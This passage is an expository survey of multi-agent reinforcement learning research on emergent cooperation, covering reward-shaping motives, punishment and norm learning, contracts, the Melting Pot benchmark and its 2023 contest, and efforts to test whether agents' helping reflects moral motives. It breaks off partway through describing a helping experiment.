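Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, added loyalty to a team by making each agent's reward a weighted mix of its own reward, its team's average and the whole group's average. They placed six agents in Cleanup, in three teams of two. With all the weight on the whole group, four agents cleaned and two picked apples, for an average reward of 230. With a fifth of the weight on the agent itself and the rest on the group, two cleaned and four picked, and the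 average rose to 306. With a fifth on the agent itself and the rest on its team, the average was 299.

The apple counts come from one typical run of each kind. In the better arrangement, each of the four pickers collected about 600 apples, or about 400 per agent when averaged across all agents. The reported 306 is presumably an average over all eight runs, so some runs probably divided the work less well.

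*Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (Radke, Larson and colleagues, 2023) uses credit assignment to explain why a little selfishness can help a group whose members share a goal. The paper analyzes a toy world with two rooms, where visiting the first room switches on a reward in the second. A lone agent earns nothing for visiting the first room. If a teammate is in the second, the agent immediately receives half of the reward and so learns that the first room is worth visiting. Larger teams worsen the problem with shared rewards described earlier, that an agent can't easily tell which of its actions helped. In a team of two, an agent that cleans gets prompt feedback, and its own choices still make a visible difference.

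The designers built in reward sharing, which removes most of the conflict, but they did not assign any agents to clean the river. The split into two cleaners and four pickers arose in training, as did the poorer split into four cleaners and two pickers.

### Motives that do not mention fairness

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded agents for affecting what others do, whether or not it benefits anyone. Agent k's influence reward at a given step is

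$$c^k = \sum_{j\neq k} D_{KL}\big[\,p(a^j \mid a^k, s^j)\;\big\|\;p(a^j \mid s^j)\,\big]$$

The left-hand term gives the probabilities of agent j's actions given what k actually did. The right-hand term gives the average of those probabilities over everything k might have done instead. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two are.

Suppose a neighbor turns toward the orchard with probability 0.9 if k moves and 0.1 if k stands still, and k does each half the time. The neighbor's average probability of turning toward the orchard is then 0.5. When k moves, its influence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37. If the neighbor ignored k, the influence would be 0.

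Groups with the influence reward collected more apples in both Cleanup and Harvest than groups without it, even those whose agents could see one another's actions. In a recorded episode of Cleanup, the one agent with the influence reward stood still except when it was going after an apple. Its neighbors learned to treat its movement as a sign that there was an apple outside their view, a signal the designers had not programmed.

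The formula has no term for welfare, so this is a better candidate for emergent cooperation than a reward for fairness. But Jaques and colleagues caution that an agent may also influence others in uncooperative ways. An agent that scares its neighbors off with a beam, for example, also changes their actions. The published curves show the best of the settings the researchers tried, so the results partly reflect their choice of weights.

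In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) added motives during training and removed them for the test. Each training episode begins by randomly setting how much of each other's rewards the agents will share. In one episode, an agent might get 70% of its reward from its own points and 30% from a partner's. In the next, all of its reward might come from its own points. Each agent sees only a noisy version of these shares, and the amount of noise varies between agents. An agent that doesn't know whether its partner has a stake in its rewards has to judge by the partner's behavior.

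In the test, the agents played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with no sharing and were accurately informed of this. Agents that had trained selfishly always defected. Baker's agents cooperated with each other, and they defected more against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated. In a three-player version, they were often less cooperative toward a player that had treated a third party badly, even though they had never met that player. Their use of reputation was unreliable, and even in the better runs they favored a proven cooperator over a known defector by at most 60%.

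Baker also reports cooperative outcomes in Cleanup and Harvest, but in another of his worlds, two agents cooperated at the expense of a third. The three agents share a simulated desert with enough food for two. After training with random preferences, two of them tended to hold the food together and keep the third away. The total number of deaths went down, but in some settings a single agent accounted for up to 90% of the deaths in an episode.

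### Moral theories written as rewards

Elizaveta Tennant, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi turned several theories from moral philosophy into intrinsic rewards for agents in their 2023 paper *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The agents play two-player matrix games repeatedly. A utilitarian agent receives the sum of both players' payoffs. A deontological agent, which follows a rule, is penalized for defecting against a partner that cooperated in the previous round. Agents modeled on virtue ethics are rewarded for equal payoffs or for cooperating.

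These rewards lead to different behavior in a Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points, mutual defection gives each 1, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. Cooperating raises the total from 4 to 6 if the partner cooperates and from 2 to 4 if the partner defects, so the utilitarian agent should always cooperate, even with a partner that exploits it. The deontological agent is forbidden only to betray a cooperator, so it may defect against a defector. An agent that cares only about equality gets the same reward from mutual defection as from mutual cooperation.

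Rewarding agents for cooperating is the clearest case of building in the result. The designer can do this here because cooperating is a single action. In Cleanup, no single action always counts as cooperating. Firing the cleaning beam at dry land helps nobody, and if everyone cleans all the time, nobody eats.

### Punishment and who pays for it

Punishment can make defecting unprofitable, but if punishing lowers an agent's own reward, each agent would prefer to leave it to the others. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, call this a second-order social dilemma and blame it for the instability they saw in earlier methods, where groups alternated between cooperating and defecting.

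Dong and colleagues illustrate the problem with a one-move game for ten players. A contributor pays 1 to add 3 to a shared pot. A punisher also contributes, and pays another 0.35 for every defector it punishes. If there are two defectors, a punisher pays 0.70 more than a contributor who doesn't punish, but both get the same protection. Dong and colleagues prove that as long as anyone might defect, learning favors contributing without punishing. The punishers disappear, and then the defectors take over. As a remedy, they push agents that behave alike in the world to punish alike too, so that contributors can't easily stop punishing without changing the rest of their behavior. In their model, a group can then settle on punishing if enough of its members punish at the start.

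The inequity aversion experiments probably avoided this problem because relief from envy outweighed the 1 point an agent lost each time it fined another. This is a better explanation than the one Dong and colleagues give, that punishing was free.

Other designers reward agents directly for punishing others. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), eight agents forage for berries of 24 colors, worth 4 points each. One color is poisonous. Eating it has no effect for 100 steps, after which the agent gets only 1 point per berry. The delay makes the cause very hard to learn, and without any rules the agents never learned to avoid the poison.

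The researchers then made the poisonous berry taboo. An agent that eats it is marked by a change of color visible to the other agents. Normally, an agent that hits another with the punishing beam loses 20 points, and its target loses 35. If the target is marked, the shooter also receives 35 points, for a net gain of 15, nearly the value of four berries. Agents first became good at punishing marked neighbors and afterwards began to avoid the taboo berry. They only had to learn that eating a berry of that color was soon followed by a loss, without understanding that it was poisonous.

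When a second taboo was added, on a harmless berry, agents ate even less poison. In the middle of training, the group's total return was also higher, even after subtracting the reward lost to extra punishment. The pointless rule, which the researchers call a silly rule, gave agents more practice at punishing and at avoiding punishment. Some populations with only the useful taboo went back to shooting unmarked agents, while those with both did not. The advantage in total return was gone by the end of training, perhaps because enforcing a pointless rule keeps reducing reward. The later paper *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022) also reports higher overall returns with the extra taboo.

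The idea came from *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018), which made a different argument for silly rules. In its model, agents use silly rules to find out whether a group still enforces its rules. Groups with many silly rules that placed little burden on agents were less likely to collapse when members wrongly doubted that others would punish. Köster's agents had to learn how to punish from scratch, so the two studies support the same conclusion through different mechanisms.

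Köster and colleagues supplied the rules themselves, along with the marks and the reward for enforcing them. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, left the content of the rules open. Every agent sees a public record of who had the chance to punish whom, what the situation looked like and whether they punished them. Each agent uses this record to train a classifier, a network that predicts whether the group would punish what the agent is seeing. The agent gets a small bonus for punishing when its classifier predicts disapproval, and a penalty twice as large for punishing when it does not.

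At first agents punish more or less at random, and some behavior happens to attract slightly more punishment. The classifiers learn this pattern and the bonus strengthens it, which makes it easier for the classifiers to learn. The researchers call this a bandwagon effect. They tested it in Allelopathic Harvest, where the group has to agree on a berry color, and in a version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution, where cleaning both equally produces no apples. In both worlds the groups converged more often on one color or one kind of pollution and earned more. Agents directed their punishment differently but did not punish less, and in Cleanup they punished more.

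A bandwagon effect can also keep a group from a better outcome. Some groups in Allelopathic Harvest settled on blue berries, which no agent prefers. By the rough estimate given earlier, an all-blue map is worth more than twice as much to each player as an evenly mixed one. But an all-red map would be worth twice as much as an all-blue one to half the players and no less to the rest.

Describing the result as "social norms emerge" understates how much support the method needs. It relies on agents visibly taking on the color of their latest work, and the researchers stopped training the classifiers after 50 million steps. When the classifiers kept learning, the group's return rose early and then fell. This may be because a behavior that has died out no longer appears in the training data, so the network loses what it learned about the group punishing it. Letting agents learn only from the punishments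 they witnessed still helped, but less than the public record did.

### Reputation, tested against people

Most added motives come from theories about people, but few of the resulting agents have ever faced a comparison with people in the same world. McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, made one, with 120 agents and 120 human participants playing Cleanup in groups of five. Their intrinsic reward compares an agent's own cleaning, c, with the group's average, c̄:

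$$r_{\text{int}} = -\alpha\,\max(\bar c - c,\,0) - \beta\,\max(c - \bar c,\,0)$$

α ranges from 2.4 to 3.0 and β from 0.16 to 0.20. At the midpoints of these ranges, an agent loses 10.8 points for cleaning 4 units less than average and 0.72 points for cleaning 4 units more, so the penalty for cleaning too little is 15 times as large.

Both agents and people played under two conditions, one where they could tell group members apart and track who had cleaned, and one where everyone looked much the same. In both populations, being identifiable led to more cleaning, higher returns and more turn-taking at the river. It also reduced territoriality, the tendency of group members to keep to their own stretch of the river.

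The increase in cleaning follows almost directly from the formula, but the turn-taking follows less directly. The formula pushes everyone toward equal contributions, which five agents could also achieve by each looking after a fifth of the river. They took turns instead, as people do, and this is a real prediction of the model.

The agents' results match the people's more in direction than in size. Setting other factors aside, the change of condition accounts for about 71% of the variation in turn-taking among the agents and about 9% among the people, by a standard calculation from the published test statistics. For the amount of cleaning, the figures are roughly 78% and 39%. People evidently differ in many other ways that affect how they play.

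The 2025 account of this experiment, *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, claims only that this model reproduces the effect of anonymity and that no earlier one does. It does not claim that concern for reputation drives the human players. Agents with inequity aversion or social value orientation don't need to know who is who, so hiding identities would probably leave them unaffected. Hiding them is therefore a useful way to choose between motives that all produce cooperation. In Wu and Silva's 2026 experiments, agents pass on opinions of one another, which extends reputation beyond what an agent has seen for itself.

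### Binding contracts

Contracts change the rewards agents receive without changing their motives. Phillip Christoffersen, Andreas Haupt and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied contracts in 2022, in Cleanup and other worlds. Before play begins, agents can agree to transfer rewards among themselves depending on what each does, and the simulator enforces the agreement.

The invented five-player cleaning game from earlier shows how this can work. A player with j others cleaning earned 20j + 20 by free-riding and 20j + 10 by cleaning. Suppose the contract makes every free-rider give up 12 points, split among the other four players. Before counting any points received from others, free-riding now yields 20j + 8 and cleaning still yields 20j + 10, so a selfish player cleans. When all five clean, no points are transferred and each player earns 90 instead of the 20 they would earn if everyone free-rode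 without the contract.

The agreement has to bind every player or none. If only four of the five were bound, the fifth would earn 100 by free-riding, so each player would want to be the one who stayed out. The contract must also refer to something the simulator can check, such as the number of tiles cleaned. Baker doubts that agents can readily write contracts over actions in complex worlds where cooperating takes a long sequence of steps. In Harvest, for example, eating an apple is harmless when the patch is full but can ruin the patch when it is nearly empty.

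The designer supplies perfect enforcement, which human groups have to build and maintain themselves. This lets the agents remain entirely selfish and decide which agreements to accept.

### Was the cooperation built in?

The obvious objection to all of this work is that it is circular, since agents rewarded for helping can be expected to help. The objection is strongest for rewards that depend directly on the behavior, such as a penalty for cleaning less than average, and for full reward sharing, which removes the conflict of interest. It also applies to punishment, because agents learned to police one another in experiments where envy, a bounty of 15 points or a bonus for agreeing with the group made policing rewarding.

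Designers also build in cooperation by selecting the settings that produce it. Hughes and colleagues swept over values of α and β, and note that the mix of agents in a group also has to be tuned. McKee and colleagues chose the weight on social value orientation that gave the highest group return. Readers see the motives and settings that worked, so they can't infer that any prosocial motive would have produced cooperation.

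A reward formula leaves much of the agents' behavior undecided. The same envy term led agents to preserve the orchard in Harvest but did not help them clean the river in Cleanup. If the designers had simply inserted cooperation, it should have appeared in both games. None of the formulas specifies that two agents should clean while three eat, that a forager should stand still when there are no apples, or that a group should outlaw red berries rather than blue ones.

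The best evidence on this side is that restraint spread from one agent to others. In the Harvest groups with a single envious agent, the other four had no added motive. They trained only on their own apples and fines, yet they learned to harvest sustainably through interacting with the envious agent. Their restraint is emergent in a fairly strong sense, even if they were only avoiding fines.

Another way to test how much cooperation depends on a motive is to remove it. Baker's agents kept reciprocating in a test without shared rewards, but they were no longer learning, so the test doesn't show that their habits would have survived further training on purely selfish rewards. Eccles and colleagues left copies of the leader to themselves in Cleanup. These copies kept learning, and they soon cleaned much less.

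A motive to cooperate can also evolve without a designer supplying it. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* describes a 2019 experiment in which Jane Wang and colleagues used simulated evolution to adjust agents' intrinsic rewards. Altruistic motives did not evolve when an agent's reproductive success depended only on its own points, but they could evolve when members of a group shared their success. The experiment's designers still decided whether success would be individual or shared.

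## Testing agents with unfamiliar partners: the Melting Pot method

Most of the experiments so far tested agents with the partners they had trained with. An agent that cooperates in these tests may have learned to cooperate in general, or it may have only learned a routine that works with those partners.

Suppose seven agents train together in Cleanup, and two learn to clean all the time while the other five only eat. The group does well, but the eaters never learn to clean because another agent always does it. If a tester then draws four of these agents at random, allowing repeats, and places them with three strangers who never clean, there is a (5/7)⁴, or 26%, chance that none of the four is a cleaner and no apples grow.

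Melting Pot's designers built it to catch failures like this. In the 2021 paper that introduced it, Leibo and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car company that doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority among human drivers and rival cars or the majority on the road. The share may also change from day to day, and the cars have to drive well in either case.

### The protocol

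A Melting Pot test has four steps:

1. **Train.** Researchers train a group of agents on a substrate by any method they like. They can add motives or let agents see one another's rewards, but they can't train on the test scenarios.
2. **Freeze.** The networks stop learning. An agent can still respond to what it sees and remembers within an episode.
3. **Mix.** The tester fills some of the places in the world with agents from the trained group, the focal population. Agents from a background population, which the focal agents have never met, fill the rest.
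4. **Score.** The tester averages the returns of the focal agents and ignores those of the background agents.

With m focal agents, the score is

$$\bar R_{\text{focal}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{focal}} \mathbb{E}[R_i]$$

A scenario combines a substrate with a particular background population and specifies how many focal and background agents take part. The focal agents trained on the same map with the same rules, so if they do worse in the scenario, the likely cause is their unfamiliar partners.

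The tester draws each focal agent independently from the trained group. Training can't assign fixed jobs because nobody knows in advance which agents will be drawn or how many. Agents can still divide the work, but only during the episode, in response to what the others are doing.

### Residents, visitors and copies

In resident mode, focal agents outnumber the strangers, and the scenario usually tests whether the group's cooperation survives a few outsiders. In visitor mode, the strangers are the majority, and the focal agents often have to work out local customs and fit in. The 2021 release also has scenarios with equal numbers of each. Universalization mode has no strangers. The tester draws one trained agent and fills every place with copies of it to see what happens when everyone behaves the same way.

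The table gives the average return per focal agent in one Cleanup scenario of each kind, from the raw scores that Leibo and colleagues published. The agents trained with the V-MPO algorithm, either on their own rewards or on a reward shared by the group.

| Cleanup setting | Trained on own reward | Trained on shared reward | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| With training partners | 0 | 188.6 | 0.1 |
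| Visitor: 3 focal agents join 4 altruists who clean and rarely eat | 280.5 | 354.5 | 69.1 |
| Resident: 4 focal agents host 3 free-riders | 0 | 28.4 | 0 |
| Universalization: 7 copies of one agent | 0.9 | 13.5 | 0 |

The agents trained on a shared reward earned 189 each with their training partners but only 14 with copies of themselves. They had probably divided the work as described above, and seven copies of an agent that does only one of the two jobs would earn almost nothing. An agent that switched between the two jobs would pass this test even if it had no concern for others.

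The self-interested agents scored nothing among themselves but 280 each when placed with the altruists. The highest-scoring behavior in this scenario is to eat and leave all the cleaning to the altruists, so a high score is not evidence of a cooperative disposition.

### How designers make the strangers

The background agents, or bots, are also trained networks. A designer decides how a bot should behave, then rewards it during training for events that produce that behavior, such as cleaning a patch of river. The designer can use information that the focal agents never receive, which makes the bot's task much easier than theirs. Before using a bot, the designer runs it in 10 to 30 episodes with other bots and rejects it if it doesn't behave as intended.

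Some behavior is too complicated to train with a single reward. One example is a Cleanup bot that cleans only when others do. To build it, the designers trained a network to carry out several simple goals on command, then wrote a short program that switches between the goals. They call this method a puppet.

In the Partnership version of Harvest, two agents must each guard an entrance and trust the other not to overharvest. The designers didn't know how to train agents that trust each other, so they penalized bots for crossing an invisible line down the middle of each room. The bots learned to treat the line as a wall, and each looked after its own half and guarded its own entrance. To a focal agent, such a bot behaves like a trustworthy partner, although it has learned only to stay on its side of the line.

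### Turning returns into scores

Returns in different scenarios are on different scales, so Leibo and colleagues convert each one to a score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{return} - \text{worst return}}{\text{best return} - \text{worst return}}$$

The worst return usually comes from an agent that acts at random, and the best from an "exploiter", an agent trained directly on the test scenario to maximize its own return. In the visitor scenario above, the exploiter earned 722.6, so the score for the agents trained on a shared reward is (354.5 − 69.1) ÷ (722.6 − 69.1), or 0.44.

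The exploiter is a poor benchmark where success requires cooperation. In the resident scenario with three free-riders, it earned 0 because it was too selfish to clean. The best return by any agent tested was 28.4, so that counts as a perfect score of 1. The same agents therefore score 1 in this scenario, where they earned 28 points each, and 0.44 in another, where they earned 354.

Agapiou and colleagues list 16 scenarios in the second release where the exploiter did no better than random, although in five of them they found a stronger replacement for it. In Coins, the random agent's return was so far below zero that every trained agent scored well by comparison, even though none had learned to cooperate. In one set of cooking scenarios, the random agent beat all the trained ones by staying out of the way of the competent bots. Anyone comparing methods should therefore look at the raw returns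 as well.

### The 2021 results

Leibo and colleagues compared three algorithms on 21 substrates and more than 80 scenarios. A3C was a well-established method, V-MPO was newer and had done very well on single-agent tasks, and OPRE was designed for multi-agent settings. They trained each algorithm once per substrate on individual rewards. They also trained it once on a shared reward in every substrate except the four purely competitive ones. V-MPO had the best average score, followed by OPRE and A3C, but the three scored similarly in worlds with mixed motives.

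The more surprising result was that training on collective reward often made agents less robust to strangers. The published returns allow a direct count over the 62 scenarios with strangers where both versions took part:

| Algorithm | Own-reward version earned more | Shared-reward version earned more | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3C | 50 | 11 | 1 |
| OPRE | 46 | 14 | 2 |
| V-MPO | 43 | 19 | 0 |

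This count overstates the effect of unfamiliar partners, because shared reward sometimes made learning itself harder. The shared-reward version of A3C was already behind when playing with its training partners in 10 of the 17 substrates.

Better evidence comes from worlds where shared reward worked well in training. In one, eight agents play a Stag Hunt by collecting tokens for "stag" or "hare" and then confronting one another. OPRE agents trained on a shared reward earned 41.6 with their training partners, while those trained on their own individual rewards earned 29.5. But when a single agent joined seven strangers who mostly played stag, the shared-reward version earned 16.4 and the individual-reward version earned 34.1.

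Leibo and colleagues explain that agents trained this way learn only to cooperate, so defectors can exploit them. That can't fully explain the low score here, because these strangers were cooperating. One of the game's rules may also contribute. When two players get equal payoffs, the one hit by the other's beam leaves the game for 200 steps. An agent trained on the group's average reward has little reason to care whether it or its partner stays in play, so it may never have learned to strike first. If so, its low score partly reflects indifference to who gets the reward, which its training encouraged.

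In Cleanup, the main exception, only agents trained on a shared reward learned to do significantly better than random agents. Cleanup accounts for 7 of the 11 scenarios where shared reward helped A3C. Leibo and colleagues conclude that agents need to balance selfishness and concern for the group according to the situation.

### What the main score leaves out

Suppose two focal agents earn 60 and 20 in a world with five background agents. The score is (60 + 20) ÷ 2 = 40, whether the background agents earn 50 each or the focal agents' arrival reduces them to 10 each. The whole group's total is 330 in the first case and 130 in the second.

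If the two focal agents could each gain 5 points by ruining the other five, their score would rise from 40 to 45 while the group lost 190 points. Training or selecting agents for this score would then favor exploitation.

Leibo and colleagues anticipate the problem but keep the focal return as the main measure because it is easy to interpret and works in every substrate, whereas the whole group's total return is always zero in a purely competitive game. For practical uses, they propose also measuring the background agents' average return and how equally returns are distributed among them. A fall in the background return would be a warning that the agents might harm people in a real application.

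Both additions are necessary. In the invented case, the five background agents have equal returns whether they earn 50 or 10, so a measure of equality alone would not show the damage. An average alone would not show that one background agent had lost everything while the others gained.

When the researchers applied these measures to the 2021 agents, they found that background agents usually earned more alongside agents trained on a shared reward, even though those agents looked less robust on the main score. Inequality among the background agents rarely got worse, but it rose slightly in a version of Chicken, where not every background agent could find a cooperator to exploit.

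Focal agents that clean for free-riders raise the background return, so a high return isn't always a good sign. A low return may come from the background agents fighting among themselves. A useful control would be to fill the focal places with more background agents and measure how much the original background agents earn.

### Melting Pot 2.0

The second release has more than 250 scenarios and lets players in the same world have different roles, with different views and actions. Agapiou and colleagues again tested three algorithms, this time with three training runs each. The ranking changed, with ACB (a slightly modified A3C) first, V-MPO second and OPRE third. The researchers attribute the change mainly to PopArt, a component that rescales rewards during learning. They had added it to ACB and OPRE, whereas in 2021 only V-MPO had it. The earlier ranking may therefore have reflected reward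 scaling more than social ability.

Agents trained on a shared reward again did worse on average, but they now did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt worlds. In 2021, the versions trained on their own rewards had earned more in 24 of 27 comparisons in those worlds. The scenarios, the agents and the number of runs had all changed since then, so the cause of the reversal is unclear.

Scenarios with the same name can also differ between releases. In the 2021 release, a lone "reciprocator" in Cleanup joined in if one other agent was cleaning, but in the second release it waits for two. One new scenario looks impossible as described, because two focal agents visit five bots that start cleaning only after at least three focal agents have.

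### The 2023 contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a public competition that used four of these worlds: Cleanup, Allelopathic Harvest, an eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma, and Territory: Rooms. In the last, nine players earn rewards by claiming walls in their own color, and they can break through walls and permanently remove one another. The organizers wanted to encourage what they call cooperative intelligence, the ability to pursue one's own goals successfully while benefiting the group, across many worlds and with many kinds of partner.

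The contest attracted more than 600 participants. In the development phase, 73 teams submitted agents and could practice on 22 public scenarios. The final ranking used 51 held-out scenarios, each run for 80 episodes. Of the 23 teams that reached this stage, 8 beat DeepMind's best earlier baseline.

During a 10-day practice phase, the teams received scores on 12 of the 51 scenarios and could adjust their agents in response, so the held-out set was not entirely new to them. The organizers also later concluded that the final scenarios were more similar to the public ones than they had intended.

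The winning team wrote a separate set of rules for each world, without using machine learning, and refined them by watching the agents play. Other successful entrants used reinforcement learning with specially designed rewards, or trained agents as a cooperative team.

The winning rules relied on telling teammates from strangers. In Cleanup, the focal agents first lined up along the west wall. At step 35, the two nearest the water became cleaners and the rest went to eat. In Territory: Rooms, every focal agent began by turning and firing its claiming beam in a fixed sequence. If a neighbor didn't do the same, the agent treated it as a stranger and tried to shoot it when it came within reach.

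At least two other teams devised ways to recognize their own agents. One planned to have its agents turn blue in Allelopathic Harvest, since few others would choose that color, but mixed up the codes for red and blue and did poorly there.

Agents using these tactics cooperate within their team, but often at the expense of everyone else. The organizers found that when focal agents earned high returns, background agents often earned low ones, especially when the teams had used hand-written rules. In one recorded episode of Territory: Rooms, as in the invented case above, two focal agents removed the only background agent and then shared the territory.

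Trivedi and colleagues drew three lessons. First, hand-written rules exploited the difference between focal and background agents more than learned policies did, a loophole the organizers had not expected. Second, ranking teams by their performance in each world would have been better than using an overall average, because the top two teams excelled in a few worlds and did badly in others. Third, using several measures of welfare would have discouraged antisocial strategies. The organizers count the learned entries that beat the baselines as progress in cooperation with new partners, but the scores support only the narrower conclusion that teams found better ways to earn rewards among strangers.

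### Was cooperation what earned the points?

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, reanalyzed the contest to separate cooperative ability from general competence. The organizers had labeled each scenario with the social skills it called for, such as reciprocity or following a convention. For each entry, the reanalysis estimates an ability θ for each of seven such demands, and a base rate ρ for demands that are absent. The expected score in a scenario is the product

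$$\Lambda = \prod_{j=1}^{7}\big[(1-\delta_j)\,\rho + \delta_j\,\theta_j\big]$$

where δ is 1 if the scenario makes demand j and 0 otherwise. With a base rate of 0.95, an entry would score 0.95⁷, or about 0.70, where no demand is present. If its ability at reciprocity is 0.6, it would score 0.95⁶ × 0.6, or about 0.44, where reciprocity is the only demand.

The high-ranking entries had high base rates, meaning they did well in scenarios that called for none of these skills. Some lower-ranking entries were estimated to be better at reciprocity, following conventions and dealing with newcomers. Tešić and colleagues suggest that leading teams may have gained much of their advantage in scenarios where cooperation didn't matter.

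The suggestion fits the recordings, but the model is only moderate evidence for it. The base rate enters the formula for every absent demand, and many demands appear in only a few scenarios, so an entry with high scores overall will tend to have a high base rate. The model also estimates abilities from focal returns, so an entry that earned a lot by exploiting reciprocators would count as good at reciprocity.

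### Results since the contest

The newer studies use different worlds and measures, so they don't provide a single best score. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that its method beat established ones with unfamiliar teammates and opponents in Melting Pot and two other test suites. The agent stores examples of how different partners and rivals behave. When it meets new ones, it retrieves similar examples and uses them to generate the settings of its own policy network. This addresses the weakness of an agent with only one routine, though two of the three suites mainly test coordination and combat rather than social dilemmas.

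Other studies use Melting Pot's worlds without testing agents with unfamiliar partners. *CoDreamer* (2024) trains and evaluates agents on four Melting Pot substrates but leaves out the scenarios with unfamiliar partners because it studies communication within a team. *One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026) uses Cleanup, Harvest and a Prisoner's Dilemma to check whether one network can play several recognizable characters. A good result "on Melting Pot" may therefore not involve unfamiliar partners at all. The contest's successor uses language models, and *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) reports that few of those agents generalized well either.

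### How much depends on who the strangers are

The 2021 results for open Harvest show that even the number of strangers can reverse a conclusion. The world had 16 players. The strangers overharvested and were quick to use their beams. The table gives the average return per focal agent.

| Algorithm and training reward | No strangers | 2 strangers | 6 strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3C, own | 16.1 | 16.1 | 16.7 |
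| A3C, shared | 51.2 | 16.4 | 5.5 |
| OPRE, own | 16.2 | 16.1 | 16.7 |
| OPRE, shared | 64.0 | 23.7 | 10.4 |
| V-MPO, own | 16.3 | 16.2 | 15.9 |
| V-MPO, shared | 65.7 | 24.5 | 13.4 |

For all three algorithms, shared-reward training came out ahead with two strangers but behind with six. The focal agents' restraint probably left more apples for the strangers to take, and the focal agents had not learned to protect those apples. A study that included only one of these scenarios would have reached a confident conclusion about which kind of training copes better with outsiders, but the other scenario would have contradicted it.

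The strangers' strategy matters as much as their number. The second release has seven Coins scenarios. In four, the partner retaliates if the focal agent takes too many coins of the partner's color, so the focal agent earns most by cooperating. In the other three, the partner always cooperates or always defects, and the focal agent earns most by grabbing every coin. A purely self-interested agent that could tell which kind of partner it had would do best in all seven. The average score of an agent that always cooperated would depend on how many retaliating partners the designers had included.

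Results for each type of partner are therefore more informative than an average. An agent gives up points when it leaves coins for a partner that can't retaliate. This is better evidence of a cooperative disposition than a high score against partners that do retaliate.

The bots' networks are also frozen, so a trick that works on a bot in the first episode will work just as well in the eightieth. Human partners would learn from the first few episodes and change how they play, which limits what the test can predict.

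## Deciding whether the behavior deserves a moral name

We can't tell why an agent in Cleanup cleaned the river from a count of cleaned tiles. The agent may have an added motive to benefit others, or cleaning may be the best way to get apples for itself. It may also have learned to clean during training and keep cleaning out of habit, whether or not anyone benefits.

Psychologists also have trouble telling which goal a helpful act serves in people and animals. In-Mind's *Altruism* compares an act that could serve either of two goals to one equation with two unknowns. Researchers can make progress by changing the situation so that the act no longer serves one of the goals, then seeing whether it continues. For example, if a student's interest continues after the grades are in, a better grade was not the ultimate goal.

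Experiments with rats show how this works and how it can go wrong. In a standard test, a free rat learns to open the door of a tube where another rat is trapped. *No evidence tube entrapment distresses rodents in typical empathy tests* lists three explanations: the free rat may be relieving the other's distress, seeking its company, or enjoying the open tube. *Dissociating neural circuits of social and prosocial reward in rat helping behavior* (Ruzal, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2026) ruled out company by keeping the rats apart after the door opened. Five of eight rats still regularly freed a cagemate, and four of eight freed a stranger of another strain. None of eight learned to open an empty tube. But *Are There Multiple Motivators for Helping Behavior in Rats?* reports that rats that had practiced freeing a partner kept opening the box when it was empty. Evidently, an act first prompted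 by another animal's presence can continue as a habit.

### Moral gridworlds

In 2020 the philosopher Julia Haas, who works at DeepMind, proposed "moral gridworlds", small simulated worlds where agents learn to value moral considerations as well as material gain. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How the evaluative nature of the mind might help* explains her starting point: minds constantly assign value to things and use those values to decide what to attend to. People can value food, but also abstractions like equality or justice. If moral judgment depends on this ability, researchers can study it with reinforcement learning, which models how value is learned.

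In *Passing the Moral Turing Test*, Haas argues that this would also make it easier to translate human norms into a form artificial systems can use. Her example is a world where an agent learns to trade off profit against fair dealing. It draws on the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, and rejection leaves both with nothing.

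Suppose the sum is 10 points, and the responder has learned to subtract half a point from an offer's value for every point its share falls below the proposer's. An offer of 2 leaves a gap of 6, so accepting is worth 2 − 3 = −1 and the agent refuses. An offer of 3 leaves a gap of 4, so accepting is worth 3 − 2 = 1 and the agent accepts. The offer at which the agent switches shows how much profit it will give up for fairness.

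An agent with a fixed rule to refuse anything below 3 would make the same choices without comparing the two shares. If the sum were raised to 100, the first agent would refuse any offer below 25, while the second would still accept 3. Matching human choices in one version of a game is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned to value fairness. The experimenter also has to change the game and check whether the agent's choices change as they would if it valued fairness.

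### The cost-insensitivity test

Haas later co-designed a test of this kind for helping. *Doing the right thing for the right reason* (Mao, Reinecke and colleagues, 2023) begins with someone who volunteers at a charity to impress a date, which people tend to judge as worse than not volunteering at all. An observer could find out what motivates the volunteer by sending the date to work elsewhere or by making the shifts longer. Even a sincere volunteer will give up if the shifts get long enough, but probably later than one who came for the date.

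Researchers measure the strength of an animal's motivation by increasing the number of responses required for a reward, for example from 2 to 4, 8 and 16, and recording the break point after which the animal stops working. Mao and colleagues applied this idea to a Melting Pot world with two agents. The tall agent can pick fruit from trees and shrubs, and gets the same reward for eating any of it. The short agent can reach only shrubs, where its attempts succeed 30% of the time, and can digest only yellow fruit. Red and yellow fruit look the same to the tall agent, so the short agent has to show which fruit it needs by trying to pick it.

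A helping event has three steps:

1. The short agent tries to pick a yellow fruit and fails.
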